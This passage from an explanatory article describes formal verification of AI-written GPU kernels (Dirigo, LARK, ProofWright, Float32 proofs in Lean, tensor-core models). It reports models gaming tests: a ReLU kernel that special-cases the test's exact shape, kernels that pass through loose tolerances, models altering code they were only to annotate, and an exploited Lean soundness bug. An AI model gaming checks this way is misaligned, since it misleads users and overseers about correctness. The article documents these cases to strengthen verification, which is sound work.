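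It works in five phases. It extracts each program's graph of operations with FX, a PyTorch tool, and expands any Triton kernels into the operations of Triton's intermediate language. It then decomposes complex operations into simpler ones and turns tensor operations into formulas for single numbers. Finally, Z3 checks whether the two programs' formulas agree for all inputs.

Because the checker reads Triton's intermediate language and not PTX, the rest of the Triton compiler belongs to its trust boundary.

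On KernelBench's single operations, the checker proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent to their baselines. It also found two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a truncated fp32 constant whose effect was about a hundredth of a typical tolerance.

A checker that ignores rounding can catch this error because the constant is part of the formula. For example, one version of GELU contains √(2/π), which is 0.7978845…, and a kernel that uses 0.797884 instead computes a different function even in exact arithmetic.

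Whether a truncated constant counts as a bug depends on how much accuracy the user needs. Every fp32 constant is rounded, so a strict checker has to decide which missing digits matter to avoid false alarms. Dirigo's default settings are less strict and accept some approximations that are less accurate than this truncated constant.

The checker's main restriction is that it handles only straight-line code without loops. Taneja and colleagues argue that language models commonly write such kernels. A Triton kernel can apply ReLU to a tile without a loop, but matrix multiplications and FlashAttention normally loop over tiles. A profile of the company in AI Engineer's *AI Kernel Generation* (2025) describes the prototype as a complement to testing rather than a general guarantee of correctness.

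### Kernels fitted to the test

The bugs in the AI CUDA Engineer dataset passed testing because random inputs rarely expose them, but some AI-written kernels pass by exploiting the test itself. The clearest case is GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged if the tensor has the exact shape used in the test, 4,096 × 393,216, and computes ReLU correctly for any other shape. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate because the code explicitly checks for the test's shape. Testing more shapes would not have exposed the problem.

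Zhang and colleagues did expose it by changing the input values and keeping the shapes. Their KernelBench-Verified repeats each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven language models had written a kernel that passed the standard test but failed one of the repeats. Twenty-six of the 35 tasks were single operations. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures.

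For the ReLU kernel, a checker like Dirigo would use Z3 to check whether max(x, 0) can differ from x, so it wouldn't need to guess the right inputs. The two differ for any negative x.

Other failures were numerical, and the tests are better at catching these. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalization kernel that computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is correct over the real numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic it can lose accuracy when the two values are large and nearly equal. For the numbers 4,096 and 4,098, the variance is 1. In fp32 the formula gives 2 if each step rounds separately, because the square of the mean, 16,785,409, rounds to 16,785,408. The kernel's error stayed below 10^-4 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3. Dirigo and Gimlet's checker would have to accept the formula, since they ignore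 rounding.

Lower precision can also be mistaken for a better algorithm. KernelBench's standard baseline runs PyTorch in full fp32, so a kernel that uses TF32 for its matrix multiplications appears much faster. Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline as well and added their extra tests. GPT-5.5's average speedup then fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop on multi-operation tasks came from the new baseline. TF32 kernels still pass under the researchers' tolerance of 10^-3.

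Some wrong kernels survived even the extra tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that passed every test and beat PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged the same six, and the team judged four of them to be real exploits:

- One kernel for a loss function multiplies each row of a matrix by the wrong targets. The output is the average over about a billion random entries, so the mistake hardly changes it.
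- A kernel for running products stops as soon as the product reaches zero and leaves the remaining outputs at zero.
- Another kernel divides by a constant where the reference computes the length of a vector. The two agree unless part of the vector is zero or close to it.
- The last one starts a recurrent network from zeros, while the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps the difference is too small for the test to detect.

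The running-product kernel is arguably not an exploit. Once a product is zero, it stays zero when multiplied by any finite number, so the kernel gives a wrong result only if a later input is infinite or NaN. Zhang and colleagues then asked for new kernels without showing the models the test inputs, and none of the four shortcuts reappeared.

The loss function also shows a weakness of checking one output at a time. Its only output depends on every entry of the matrix, so the formula for it would have about a billion terms. Vu and Tan's RACER reduces the work by shrinking the tensors before the check, much as TrainVerify does. It found 82 bugs among 2,408 production library kernels, 76 of them previously unknown.

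Absolute tolerances can also let incorrect kernels pass. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), the correct outputs of KernelBench's softmax task are all below about 4 × 10^-6, so a tensor of zeros passes even with a tolerance of 10^-4. One AI-written kernel passed even though it filled in only 0.3% of its output and its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1. Nearly every output location is wrong, so comparing formulas at almost any location would expose the error.

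Sometimes the task itself lets a wrong kernel pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example relu(x − 2), which is zero for every input between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zero passes any test in that range. A proof would help here because it also covers inputs above 2. Extra tests, written by a language model and checked by hand, showed that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

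A proof would not help with three other tasks, whose references return zero for every possible input. One of them reduces each row to its maximum, then subtracts the mean of that single number, which is the number itself. For these tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote kernels that just return zeros, with measured speedups of 34 to 235 times. Those kernels are equivalent to their references, so a checker would correctly accept them. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks from the benchmark.

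## LARK and ProofWright: proofs written by language models

Volta, Dirigo and Gimlet's checker all search for proofs with fixed procedures, so none of them can verify a kernel whose proof needs an argument its procedure lacks. A language model can try any argument it can write down, and a proof assistant can catch its mistakes.

Lean translates every proof into a minimal language and passes it to a small program that checks each step. Lean's developers call this program the kernel, but it is unrelated to GPU kernels. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users therefore don't have to trust the software that produced the proof. They don't have to trust a language model either, because if it writes a faulty proof, the check fails. The model can then use the error message to try again.

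However, Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its user intended. Suppose a model has to prove that a kernel computes ReLU, and it may write both the theorem and the proof. It could prove only that the kernel is correct for every positive input, which would be true even of GPT-5.5's kernel that returned its input unchanged. If the theorem assumed a condition that no input can meet, it would be true of any kernel.

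Errors of this kind are common. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of Lean benchmarks that found missing conditions, oversimplified problems and theorems that hold for trivial reasons. It also cites a case in which models changed a program they were only supposed to annotate. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) warns that a model translating a mathematical text into Lean can change its meaning to get Lean to accept it. The theorem therefore has to come from a source that the model writing the proof doesn't control.

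### ProofWright

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) uses language models to prove two kinds of facts about CUDA kernels. The first is safety, meaning that a kernel has no data races and no invalid memory accesses. ProofWright proves this with VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs in which a thread needs permission to use a memory location. A thread needs the whole permission to write to the location, but any fraction of it is enough to read. The fractions for one location never add up to more than 1, so no other thread can use a location while one thread may write to it. A language model adds annotations that describe how the threads share these permissions, and VerCors checks them with an SMT solver.

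Chatterjee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write kernels for KernelBench's 100 single operations. ProofWright proved 74 of them safe, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. The annotations for another 17 looked reasonable but the solver failed, and the model found no suitable annotations for the remaining nine. The model used a guide that it had built up from earlier successful proofs. Without the guide, it verified at most 13 kernels.

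The annotations include conditions under which the kernel is safe, such as a fixed number of threads per block. The model chooses these conditions itself, so Chatterjee and colleagues run basic checks to confirm that they can be met.

ProofWright's second goal is to prove that the CUDA kernel is equivalent to the PyTorch reference. A conventional program translates the reference into Rocq. A language model then writes its own Rocq version of what the kernel computes and proves that the two versions are equal. The model also turns its Rocq formula into an annotation, and VerCors checks the CUDA code against it. No tool checks that the annotation matches the Rocq formula, so Chatterjee and colleagues compared them by hand.

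This worked for 14 of the 100 kernels, all of them simple operations such as ReLU in which each thread computes one output entry. It failed on sums and other operations that combine results from several threads. VerCors also lacks support for tensor cores.

The paper's ReLU example illustrates the risk of the unchecked step. ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, and the Rocq proof uses this formula. The printed CUDA code and its annotation omit the brackets, leaving x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2 and −1 instead of 0 for x = −2. VerCors would not detect this mistake, because the code and the annotation agree. The missing brackets may only be a typing error in the paper, but a real error could go undetected in the same way.

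### The theorem LARK has to prove

LARK, released in November 2026, compares a PyTorch reference with a kernel written in PTX, CUDA or HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Language models write the proofs in Lean, but they don't write the theorem, which is determined by fixed definitions and the task's list of inputs, outputs and launch settings.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues explain the method with a matrix multiplication kernel that a language model wrote in about 300 lines of PTX. It multiplies a 64 × 256 matrix A by a 256 × 512 matrix B, both in fp16. The kernel uses 32 blocks of one warp each, and each block computes a 16 × 64 tile of the output.

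Every output entry is a sum of 256 products, which the warp adds up in 16 rounds. In each round, its threads copy a piece of A and a piece of B into shared memory, and the tensor cores multiply the pieces and add the result to running totals. The correct kernel has a barrier at the end of each round. The faulty version lacks this barrier, so one thread can overwrite shared memory with the next pieces while another is still reading the current ones.

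The faulty kernel can pass every test, because on a given GPU the whole warp may finish reading before any thread writes. PTX doesn't guarantee this order.

The theorem for the correct version assumes that A and B are in memory where the task places them, that no two arrays overlap and that the kernel starts with the declared number of threads. It states that the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the exact product AB in the memory reserved for the output. This covers all matrices of these sizes, whatever else is in memory at the start. It also covers all 32 blocks, whereas Volta compares only the first block of each kernel.

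### A model of the GPU in Lean

The theorem depends on a precise definition of what a GPU does. LARK's machine model, written in Lean, tracks each thread's position in the program, its registers and every level of memory. A memory cell holds a real number, an integer or a true/false value, or is uninitialized. The model counts −∞ as a real number because many kernels use it as the starting value of a running maximum.

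Reading an empty cell, reading a value as the wrong type, and producing NaN are all faults. A kernel that might cause a fault gets no certificate. The execution model also limits the number of steps, so the proof has to show that the kernel finishes. But the model's memory is unbounded, so LARK doesn't guarantee that a kernel stays within its allocated memory on a real GPU.

A fixed table defines each operation. Before adding a definition to it, Zhang, Nie and colleagues run the operation on a GPU with random inputs and compare the results with the definition. In one case the definition was e^x, and the comparison showed that the hardware computes 2^x.

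A fixed translator then converts the kernel's text into data for Lean. It rejects any kernel with an operation that isn't in the table. To catch misreadings, a separate formatter turns the data back into text, which must match the original byte for byte. If the translator misread an addition as a subtraction, the formatter would print a subtraction and the comparison would fail. An error could pass only if the formatter made a mistake that exactly undid it. People therefore have to trust the formatter but not the translator's reader, which is much longer (1,405 lines for PTX, compared with the formatter's 320).

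### Three proofs for each kernel

LARK first has to prove that the kernel is free of data races. It splits the kernel's run into phases at the barriers. Within a phase, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes. The translator expresses each thread's addresses as formulas in the thread number and loop counters. It uses these formulas to generate the necessary lemmas and their proofs, which Lean checks. If the translator can't find such a formula, a language model attempts the proof.

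The faulty matrix multiplication reads the current pieces and stores the next ones in the same phase. The proof fails, and LARK reports two threads that use the same cell of shared memory, which indicates where the barrier belongs. With the barrier, the two steps are in different phases and the proof succeeds.

In a race-free kernel, the order in which threads run within a phase doesn't affect the result, so the machine model can run them one after another. Volta relies on the same principle. LARK takes it from earlier research, going back to a 1975 paper by Lipton, and does not prove it in Lean.

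The second proof concerns the program's structure. The translated kernel is a flat list of instructions in which a loop is a jump to an earlier line, so there is no loop counter on which to base a proof by induction. A language model therefore divides the list into segments and rewrites the program with explicit loops. In the example, the 16 rounds become one loop, and 12 load and multiply instructions inside it become a shorter sequence that runs four times. The model then has to prove in Lean that the new program always has the same effect as the flat one.

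For the third proof, the language model shows segment by segment that the restructured program computes the same result as the PyTorch reference. In a matrix multiplication this comes down to an induction over the rounds. After j rounds, the running total for row r and column c should be

A[r, 0]·B[0, c] + A[r, 1]·B[1, c] + … + A[r, 16j − 1]·B[16j − 1, c]

This is true before the first round, when the total is zero. If it is true after j rounds, the next round adds the next 16 products, so it is also true after j + 1. After 16 rounds the total contains all 256 products, as the definition of AB requires.

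Zhang, Nie and colleagues also tried skipping the restructuring. Claude Opus 5.5 still verified a FlashAttention kernel but used 29% more input than with restructuring. For two shorter kernels, the direct proof needed less input.

### What a certificate takes for granted

A successful run produces a certificate containing the theorem, its proof and a list of assumptions. LARK exports the certificate as a separate Lean project, so others can recheck the proof without using LARK. The table shows the main parts of the trust boundary.

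| Assumption | Reason to believe it |
|---|---|
| The machine model describes the GPU correctly, apart from rounding | People reviewed it |
| Race-free threads can run in any order | Earlier research |
| Each operation has the right definition | Comparison with a real GPU on random inputs |
| Approximate functions and four rounded constants are exact | None: a deliberate simplification |
| The Lean version of the PyTorch reference is faithful | Comparison with PyTorch on random inputs |
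| The formatter prints the kernel's data correctly | It is short enough to inspect |
| The theorem describes the task's real inputs, outputs and launch settings | The certificate quotes them, and the task's tests use the same list |
| Lean and its mathematical library are correct | Wide use and independent checkers |

Most of these assumptions are the same for every kernel, so people can review them before anyone writes a kernel. The certificate also depends on the GPU makers' compilers, which the published list doesn't mention.

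The Lean version of the reference is probably the weakest entry, because language models help write it and only tests check it. If it left out something that random inputs rarely expose, a kernel with the same omission could get a certificate. The models write the Lean version without seeing the kernel, which makes a shared omission less likely. A person can also review the Lean version once and reuse it for every kernel that implements the same operation.

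Lean itself has had bugs that language models can exploit. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean was missing a check. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. They have since fixed three more such flaws in Lean, which they found with AI, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

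Exploiting the Collatz bug meant bypassing Lean's usual front end, which is unlikely to happen by honest mistake, but a model that tries everything to get its proof accepted might do it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in an isolated environment, comparing its theorem with a trusted copy, and rechecking the proof with independent checkers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise advises running extra tests on AI-generated Lean code.

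LARK's own acceptance test is less strict. It requires that the proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Users can apply stricter checks to the exported project, and this has recently become easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with four additional checkers. Claude models wrote one of the four, along with a proof of its consistency.

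### Results and costs

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark with 12 single operations and five fused ones. They generated one kernel per task and language in advance, and every model had to verify the same kernels. The table shows how many of the 12 single operations each model verified. The last column gives the average input per successful proof for PTX and CUDA, in millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), including input from failed attempts.

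| Model | PTX | CUDA | HIP | Input tokens per proof (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 466 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2,170 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1,617 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3,313 |

All four models verified ReLU and two similar functions that operate on each entry separately. The two GLM models also verified softmax and most of the normalization kernels, but only GLM 5.3 verified the convolution and the ordinary matrix multiplication. No model verified the depthwise convolution, which filters each channel of an image separately. Each time GLM 5.3 failed, it had reached the spending limit of $100 per kernel, so a larger budget might have added a few more proofs.

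Of the five fused operations, which include FlashAttention, GLM 5.3 verified one and Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five. Opus used an average of 107 million input tokens per kernel, ranging from 16 million for a rotary position embedding to 204 million for a form of attention with shared keys and values. It wrote only about 1.7 million tokens per kernel. Most of the input was earlier conversation that the system resent at every turn.

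With GLM 5.3, a successful LARK proof of a single operation cost about $73. Volta checked one block of a FlashAttention kernel in under three minutes on one processor core, without a language model. LARK costs more, but its proofs cover every block and start from PyTorch code, and a separate program can check them. LARK also handles RMSNorm, which the original Volta couldn't.

The verified PTX kernels ran on average 1.46 times as fast as the best available library from a GPU maker or another developer, for the 14 tasks where one existed. But the tensors were small, and every PTX kernel finished in about 11 microseconds or less. For batched matrix multiplication, NVIDIA's library was 1.3 times as fast as the verified kernel, using hardware features that LARK doesn't support.

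### Forty-two mutants

To test whether LARK detects errors, Zhang, Nie and colleagues made 42 mutants of kernels it had already verified, each with one small fault. They changed an arithmetic operation, a memory access, a register or a loop's range, or they removed or moved a barrier. The mutants covered ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication in all three languages, and LARK rejected all of them.

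The translator's checks caught 11 mutants, and another 10 failed the race-freedom proof. Three needed an assumption that the task didn't allow. For the other 18, the equivalence proof failed and a language model concluded that the kernel computed the wrong function, which a second model confirmed.

Those 18 diagnoses don't prove that the kernels are faulty, because an attempted proof can also fail when the kernel is correct. In the other experiments, the first model wrongly reported a fault in a correct kernel three times, and the second model rejected the diagnosis each time. A wrong diagnosis can cause a false alarm, but it can't produce a certificate for a faulty kernel.

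Errors in the theorem's assumptions are more dangerous. These assumptions and the way LARK reads a kernel's output both belong to the trust boundary, so a proof about an individual kernel would not protect against a mistake in either. The team had corrected some of the assumptions, and the way LARK reads output, before the final runs that produced the mutant results.

### Ten production kernels

Zhang, Nie and colleagues also tested LARK on ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. Seven come from vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models, and the other three come from FlashInfer, llm.c and flash-attention-minimal. LARK verified nine of the ten, four with GLM 5.3 and five with Opus 5.5.

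None of the nine proofs applies to a kernel exactly as its project ships it. LARK accepts only a restricted form of code, so Zhang, Nie and colleagues first rewrote every kernel in 6 to 12 recorded steps. Most steps changed only the form, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another or copying helper functions into the kernel. But in nine of the ten kernels, including the one LARK rejected, at least one step changed the meaning. The exception was SGLang's kernel for a fused addition and RMSNorm.

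Some of these changes are minor. Three kernels use 32-bit indices instead of 64-bit ones, which makes no difference at the tested sizes. Other changes remove part of what the kernel does. One vLLM kernel normally unpacks weights stored in AWQ, a format that compresses each weight to four bits, and then multiplies by them. The verified version takes fp16 weights instead, so the proof doesn't cover the unpacking code. Similarly, the verified rotary embedding from vLLM no longer looks up each token's position in a table.

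LARK rejected a softmax kernel from llm.c, a small training program in C and CUDA, because of a data race that is also in the original code. In its last pass, the kernel writes the results for a row of C entries. Each thread handles several positions k, some of them beyond the end of the row. To avoid an invalid access, the kernel reads the output at index min(C − 1, k), which is the last entry for any position past the end. Another thread may be writing that entry at the same time, because no barrier separates the read from the write.

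The race is harmless because each thread uses the value it read only if k is less than C, in which case the same thread will write that entry. Past the end of the row, the thread discards the value. The output therefore never depends on timing, and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. GLM 5.3 found the race while attempting to prove race freedom, and identified thread 0 as the reader and thread 80 as the writer of entry 50,256.

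LARK rejects harmless races as well as harmful ones because its proof rules out any conflicting access, whether or not the kernel uses the value. The llm.c kernel produces correct output, so the rejection is a false alarm if output is the only criterion. Adding one line that makes each thread check that `k < C` before reading fixes the race, and Opus 5.5 verified the corrected version.

### Exact arithmetic

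All of LARK's theorems are about exact arithmetic. Like Volta, LARK ignores changes of number format, such as the final conversion to fp16 in the matrix multiplication. It would also accept a softmax that risks overflow because it doesn't subtract the largest score first.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues leave rounding and overflow to a numerical test on a GPU, and state its tolerance next to the theorem. Their certificates therefore combine a proof about the formula with an ordinary accuracy test. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne (2026) instead has language models write Lean proofs about floating-point values.

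## Proofs in actual floating-point arithmetic

Volta, Dirigo and LARK work with real numbers and leave rounding, overflow and NaN to ordinary tests. Browne, Lee and Salvi include rounding in the proof. They had language models write CUDA kernels for KernelBench tasks and prove in Lean that each kernel returns exactly the 32-bit values its reference defines for every input.

### Two fixed translators

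ProofWright used a language model to translate the kernel for the equivalence proof, and people had to compare the translation with the code by hand. Browne and colleagues used conventional programs to translate both the reference and the kernel.

The first program extracts the reference's graph of operations with PyTorch's FX tool and replaces each operation with its definition in TorchLean. Browne and colleagues also wrote 30 specifications and proved in Lean that each imported graph meets its specification.

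The other program handles a subset of CUDA. It parses the kernel with the compiler Clang and rewrites it for Velvet, a Lean library for proving facts about programs with loops and mutable arrays. The rewritten kernel does the threads' work sequentially in a fixed order, finishing each phase between barriers before starting the next. The translator adds conditions on array sizes and launch settings, but the required output comes from the PyTorch side, so the model that writes the kernel can't weaken that requirement.

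*TorchLean* explains that its definitions don't fix the type of number, so the same definition of matrix multiplication can apply to real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Browne and colleagues chose Lean's 32-bit type, Float32. Before version 4.33.0, Lean could calculate with Float32 but had no definition of it to use in proofs. The release notes for that version describe a new model of Float32 arithmetic, comparisons and conversions, which the developers compared with the hardware on a standard set of test cases.

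### Exponentials as unknown symbols

The new model doesn't cover exponentials, sines and similar functions. The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic requires the correctly rounded result for addition and multiplication, but only recommends it for these functions. The exact value of e^x can lie extremely close to the midpoint between two floating-point numbers, and it is hard to know in advance how many digits a program must compute to tell which is nearer.

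Browne and colleagues therefore treat CUDA's exponential function, `expf`, as an unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is enough for a sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + expf(−x)). The specification applies `expf` to the same argument, then performs the same addition and division, so the results agree whatever `expf` returns. Both language models wrote such a kernel, and the proof required no further input from them.

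The theorem applies to a real GPU only if PyTorch and the kernel use exponential functions that return the same bits. That holds if both run on the same device and call the same library routine, but it can fail if PyTorch runs on a CPU.

A proof that treats exp as an unknown symbol also can't use the rule e^a·e^b = e^(a+b). Over the real numbers, this rule shows that e^x/(1 + e^x) equals 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In fp32 the two differ at x = 100, where the first divides infinity by infinity and gives NaN, while the second gives 1. Without the rule, the method can't prove this false identity. But Volta's proof for FlashAttention depends on the same rule, so the method also can't prove that a streaming softmax equals the plain one, though the two round differently anyway.

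### Results on thirty problems

Browne and colleagues chose 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle and gave each language model up to five attempts per problem. An attempt didn't count if the CUDA translator rejected the code.

In each attempt, Velvet turns the theorem into smaller conditions and sends the ones it can to the SMT solver cvc5. If that fails, a second language-model agent has 300 seconds to finish the proof, supply lemmas for the solver or explain why the kernel is wrong. VerCors separately checks the CUDA code for data races and invalid memory accesses, using annotations from the model that wrote the kernel.

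The table gives the number of problems on which each model passed the equivalence proof in Lean, the safety proof in VerCors, and both with the same kernel.

| Kind of problem | Problems | Claude Opus 5: Lean / VerCors / both | GPT-5.6 Terra: Lean / VerCors / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by entry | 11 | 11 / 11 / 11 | 6 / 11 / 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 6 / 4 |
| Matrix multiplication fused with other steps | 7 | 7 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
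| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 / 23 / 22 | 18 / 23 / 11 |

The last figure in each group matters most because the Lean proof concerns the sequential version and assumes that the real kernel has no races, which VerCors has to establish. A problem can pass Lean in one attempt and VerCors in another, which is why Opus proved all four softmax and norm problems in each tool but only three with the same kernel in both.

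A safety proof can fail even when the kernel is safe. VerCors rejected Opus's first version of one matrix multiplication although every access was valid. In the next attempt, Opus left the code unchanged but stated the array sizes and repeated them as conditions inside the loops, and VerCors accepted it.

Every check ran on an ordinary workstation, so the experiment required no GPU. It took about 9 hours for Opus and 14 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Browne and colleagues ran each model only once and did not try to produce fast kernels, so the results show that such proofs are possible for simple kernels but do not establish this for competitively fast ones.

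The proofs also differ in what readers must trust. When cvc5 reports that a condition holds, Velvet accepts the answer without a proof that Lean could check, and the sigmoid proofs depend on such answers. Lean does check the proofs and lemmas that the second agent writes, and an audit confirms that they use only the three standard axioms. A proof can combine the two methods, with Lean checking a lemma that cvc5 uses for the last step. VerCors also relies on SMT solvers. Browne and colleagues assume that the sequential version faithfully represents the CUDA code.

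### Negative zero, NaN and a fast exponential

Floating-point formats have two zeros, +0 and −0. Ordinary comparisons treat them as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives +∞ and −∞. In a fused kernel, Opus wrote ReLU as "if y < 0, return 0, otherwise return y". When y is −0, it is not less than 0, so the kernel returned −0, while the reference returns +0. The proof failed because Lean's equality compares bits. The kernel would have been correct over the real numbers, which have only one zero.

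Opus needed several attempts to fix this. One version replaced y < 0 with y ≤ 0. It agrees with the reference on every input, but the automatic proof failed to relate the code to the maximum in the specification. A later version, which returns positive numbers and NaN unchanged and +0 for everything else, passed.

The second discrepancy concerns NaN, which usually means that something went wrong earlier in a calculation. CUDA's `fmaxf` function ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number, so the maximum of NaN and 0 is 0. The reference's maximum returns NaN. A ReLU kernel based on `fmaxf` would therefore replace NaN with 0 and hide any earlier error.

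GPT-5.6 Terra used `fmaxf` to find the largest score in a softmax, and its kernel failed in all five attempts. For a row containing 1, NaN and 2, the kernel computes a maximum of 2, while the reference computes NaN. Browne and colleagues count this as a real mismatch, but the rejection looks like another false alarm because the difference shouldn't affect the final output. The exponential of NaN is NaN, so the sum and every output in the row become NaN in both versions. A proof that treats the exponential as an unknown symbol can't use this fact.

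The third case involves ELU, an activation function that uses an exponential for negative inputs. GPT-5.6 Terra called `__expf`, CUDA's faster and less accurate exponential, instead of `expf`. The translator gives the two functions different symbols, so the proof failed, and the model switched back to `expf` in its next attempt. Dirigo accepts replacing `expf` with `__expf` by default, and LARK assumes that approximate functions are exact.

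### The order of summation becomes part of the specification

A floating-point specification of matrix multiplication has to fix the order in which the products are added. In single precision, adding 2^24, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 2^24, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If the specification uses that order, a kernel that adds the two ones first returns the exact answer, but the proof that it matches the specification would fail.

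Tiling does not always cause this problem, because a kernel that carries one running total from tile to tile keeps the left-to-right order. Totaling each tile separately or splitting a sum among threads changes the order, and these are among the most useful ways to speed up long sums. The tool numoracle avoids such rejections by allowing any order within an error bound.

The specified order may not be the one PyTorch uses. On GPUs, PyTorch often passes matrix multiplications to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* shows that cuBLAS chooses its summation order based on the matrices' shapes. A kernel proved to match the specification can therefore return different bits from PyTorch.

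The proof covers the CUDA source, so the compiler could also change the result's bits. NVIDIA's compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one fused multiply-add. A real-number proof would still hold after this change.

Fixing the order of additions need not slow a kernel much. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* presents Triton kernels whose results match cuBLAS's bit for bit. On large matrix multiplications, they ran at 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed, compared with 61–88% for PyTorch's own Triton kernels, which may add in any order.

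The kernels matched cuBLAS on 110,753 of 110,813 random shapes. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS, which omits the last few products of some very long sums. For example, if both matrices contain only ones and each sum has 8,648 terms, every entry of the product should be 8,648, but cuBLAS can return 8,640. That error is below 0.1%, so a loose tolerance would hide it.

The same paper's checker for PTX and AMD assembly code checks for bitwise equality without using floating-point algebra. It records which values each kernel adds, and in what grouping, and accepts two kernels only if these records match. Across 51,152 compiled versions of 47 Triton kernels, no two versions that the checker accepted as equal returned different bits.

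For an ordinary fp16 matrix multiplication, the checker correctly recognized all 6,304 versions as equal. Their tile sizes differed, but each tensor core kept adding to the same total in the same order. The checker did much worse on FlashAttention, sorting 2,720 versions into 2,655 groups when they produced only 266 distinct sets of outputs. Many of the differences it reported were false alarms, but many were real. The kernel rescales its running output after every block of keys, so changing the block size changes the number of roundings.

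### What a tensor core computes

Lean's model defines the sum of two floating-point numbers, but a tensor core sums as many as 32 products and a running total in one step. NVIDIA's PTX documentation does not specify the order or the rounding. A bit-level proof therefore needs a definition of this operation, which researchers have to infer from experiments.

Valpey and colleagues (2025) wrote such a definition for an SMT solver, covering NVIDIA's Volta, Turing and Ampere GPUs. Where the hardware's behavior was uncertain, they wrote each possible behavior as a formula and used the solver to find inputs that would give different results. They then ran those inputs on a GPU to see which formula was right.

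Earlier studies had reported that tensor cores round sums toward zero. Valpey and colleagues tested this on 2 − 2^-40. Rounding the exact result toward zero would give 2 − 2^-23, the largest fp32 number below 2, but the tensor core returns 2. It lines up the digits of the two numbers and drops those of 2^-40, which lie too far to the right, before subtracting.

They also found that the core doesn't normalize intermediate sums, or shift them back into standard form, after each addition. Adding four products and a running total takes three extra binary digits at the front, because the result can be almost five times as large as the largest term. Ampere adds more products per step and should need a fourth extra digit, but the solver ran for six hours without determining whether it does.

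Valpey and colleagues used the definition to compare two published methods that multiply 32-bit matrices on 16-bit tensor cores by splitting each number into parts. They found inputs for which the newer method, by Ootomo and Yokota, is less accurate than the older one, by Markidis and colleagues, although it was supposed to be more accurate.

### Later models

Two teams have since built software models that reproduce tensor cores' results bit for bit. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers NVIDIA GPUs from Volta to Blackwell and two generations of AMD GPUs. In its model for most NVIDIA formats, the core multiplies each pair of inputs exactly, then shifts the products and the running total to line up with the largest exponent. It keeps a fixed number of binary digits after the point and drops the rest. It adds the remaining values exactly, so the order of addition within a step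 doesn't affect the result, and then converts the total to the output format.

In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) measured the number of products per step and the number of digits kept. The table shows their results for fp32 output. The FP8 figures are for each GPU's native FP8 circuits.

| GPU | Generation | fp16: products per step | fp16: binary digits kept | FP8: products per step | FP8: binary digits kept |
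|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | 4 | 23 | – | – |
| A100 | Ampere | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| L40S | Ada Lovelace | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | Hopper | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

Suppose a tensor core adds four fp16 products, each equal to 2^-25, to a running total of 1. The exact answer, 1 + 2^-23, is an fp32 number. The H100 returns this answer because it keeps 25 bits after the binary point, but the V100 and A100 drop all four products and return 1. The losses are larger in FP8. If one product is 1 and the other 31 are each 2^-14, the H100 returns 1, while the B200 returns the correct sum, about 1.0019.

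The result can depend on the factors of each product as well as its value. On a V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two copies of 2^-23. They got 2.25 + 2^-22 when they computed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when they computed it as 1 × 2.25. The core doesn't normalize the product 1.5 × 1.5 before aligning it with the others, which leaves room for one more bit.

Valpey and colleagues had not reported this behavior, which is not rare. An earlier model by Khattak, Mikaitis and a colleague, which also lacked it, disagreed with the V100 on 22.5% of random fp16 inputs and with the A100 on 15.5%.

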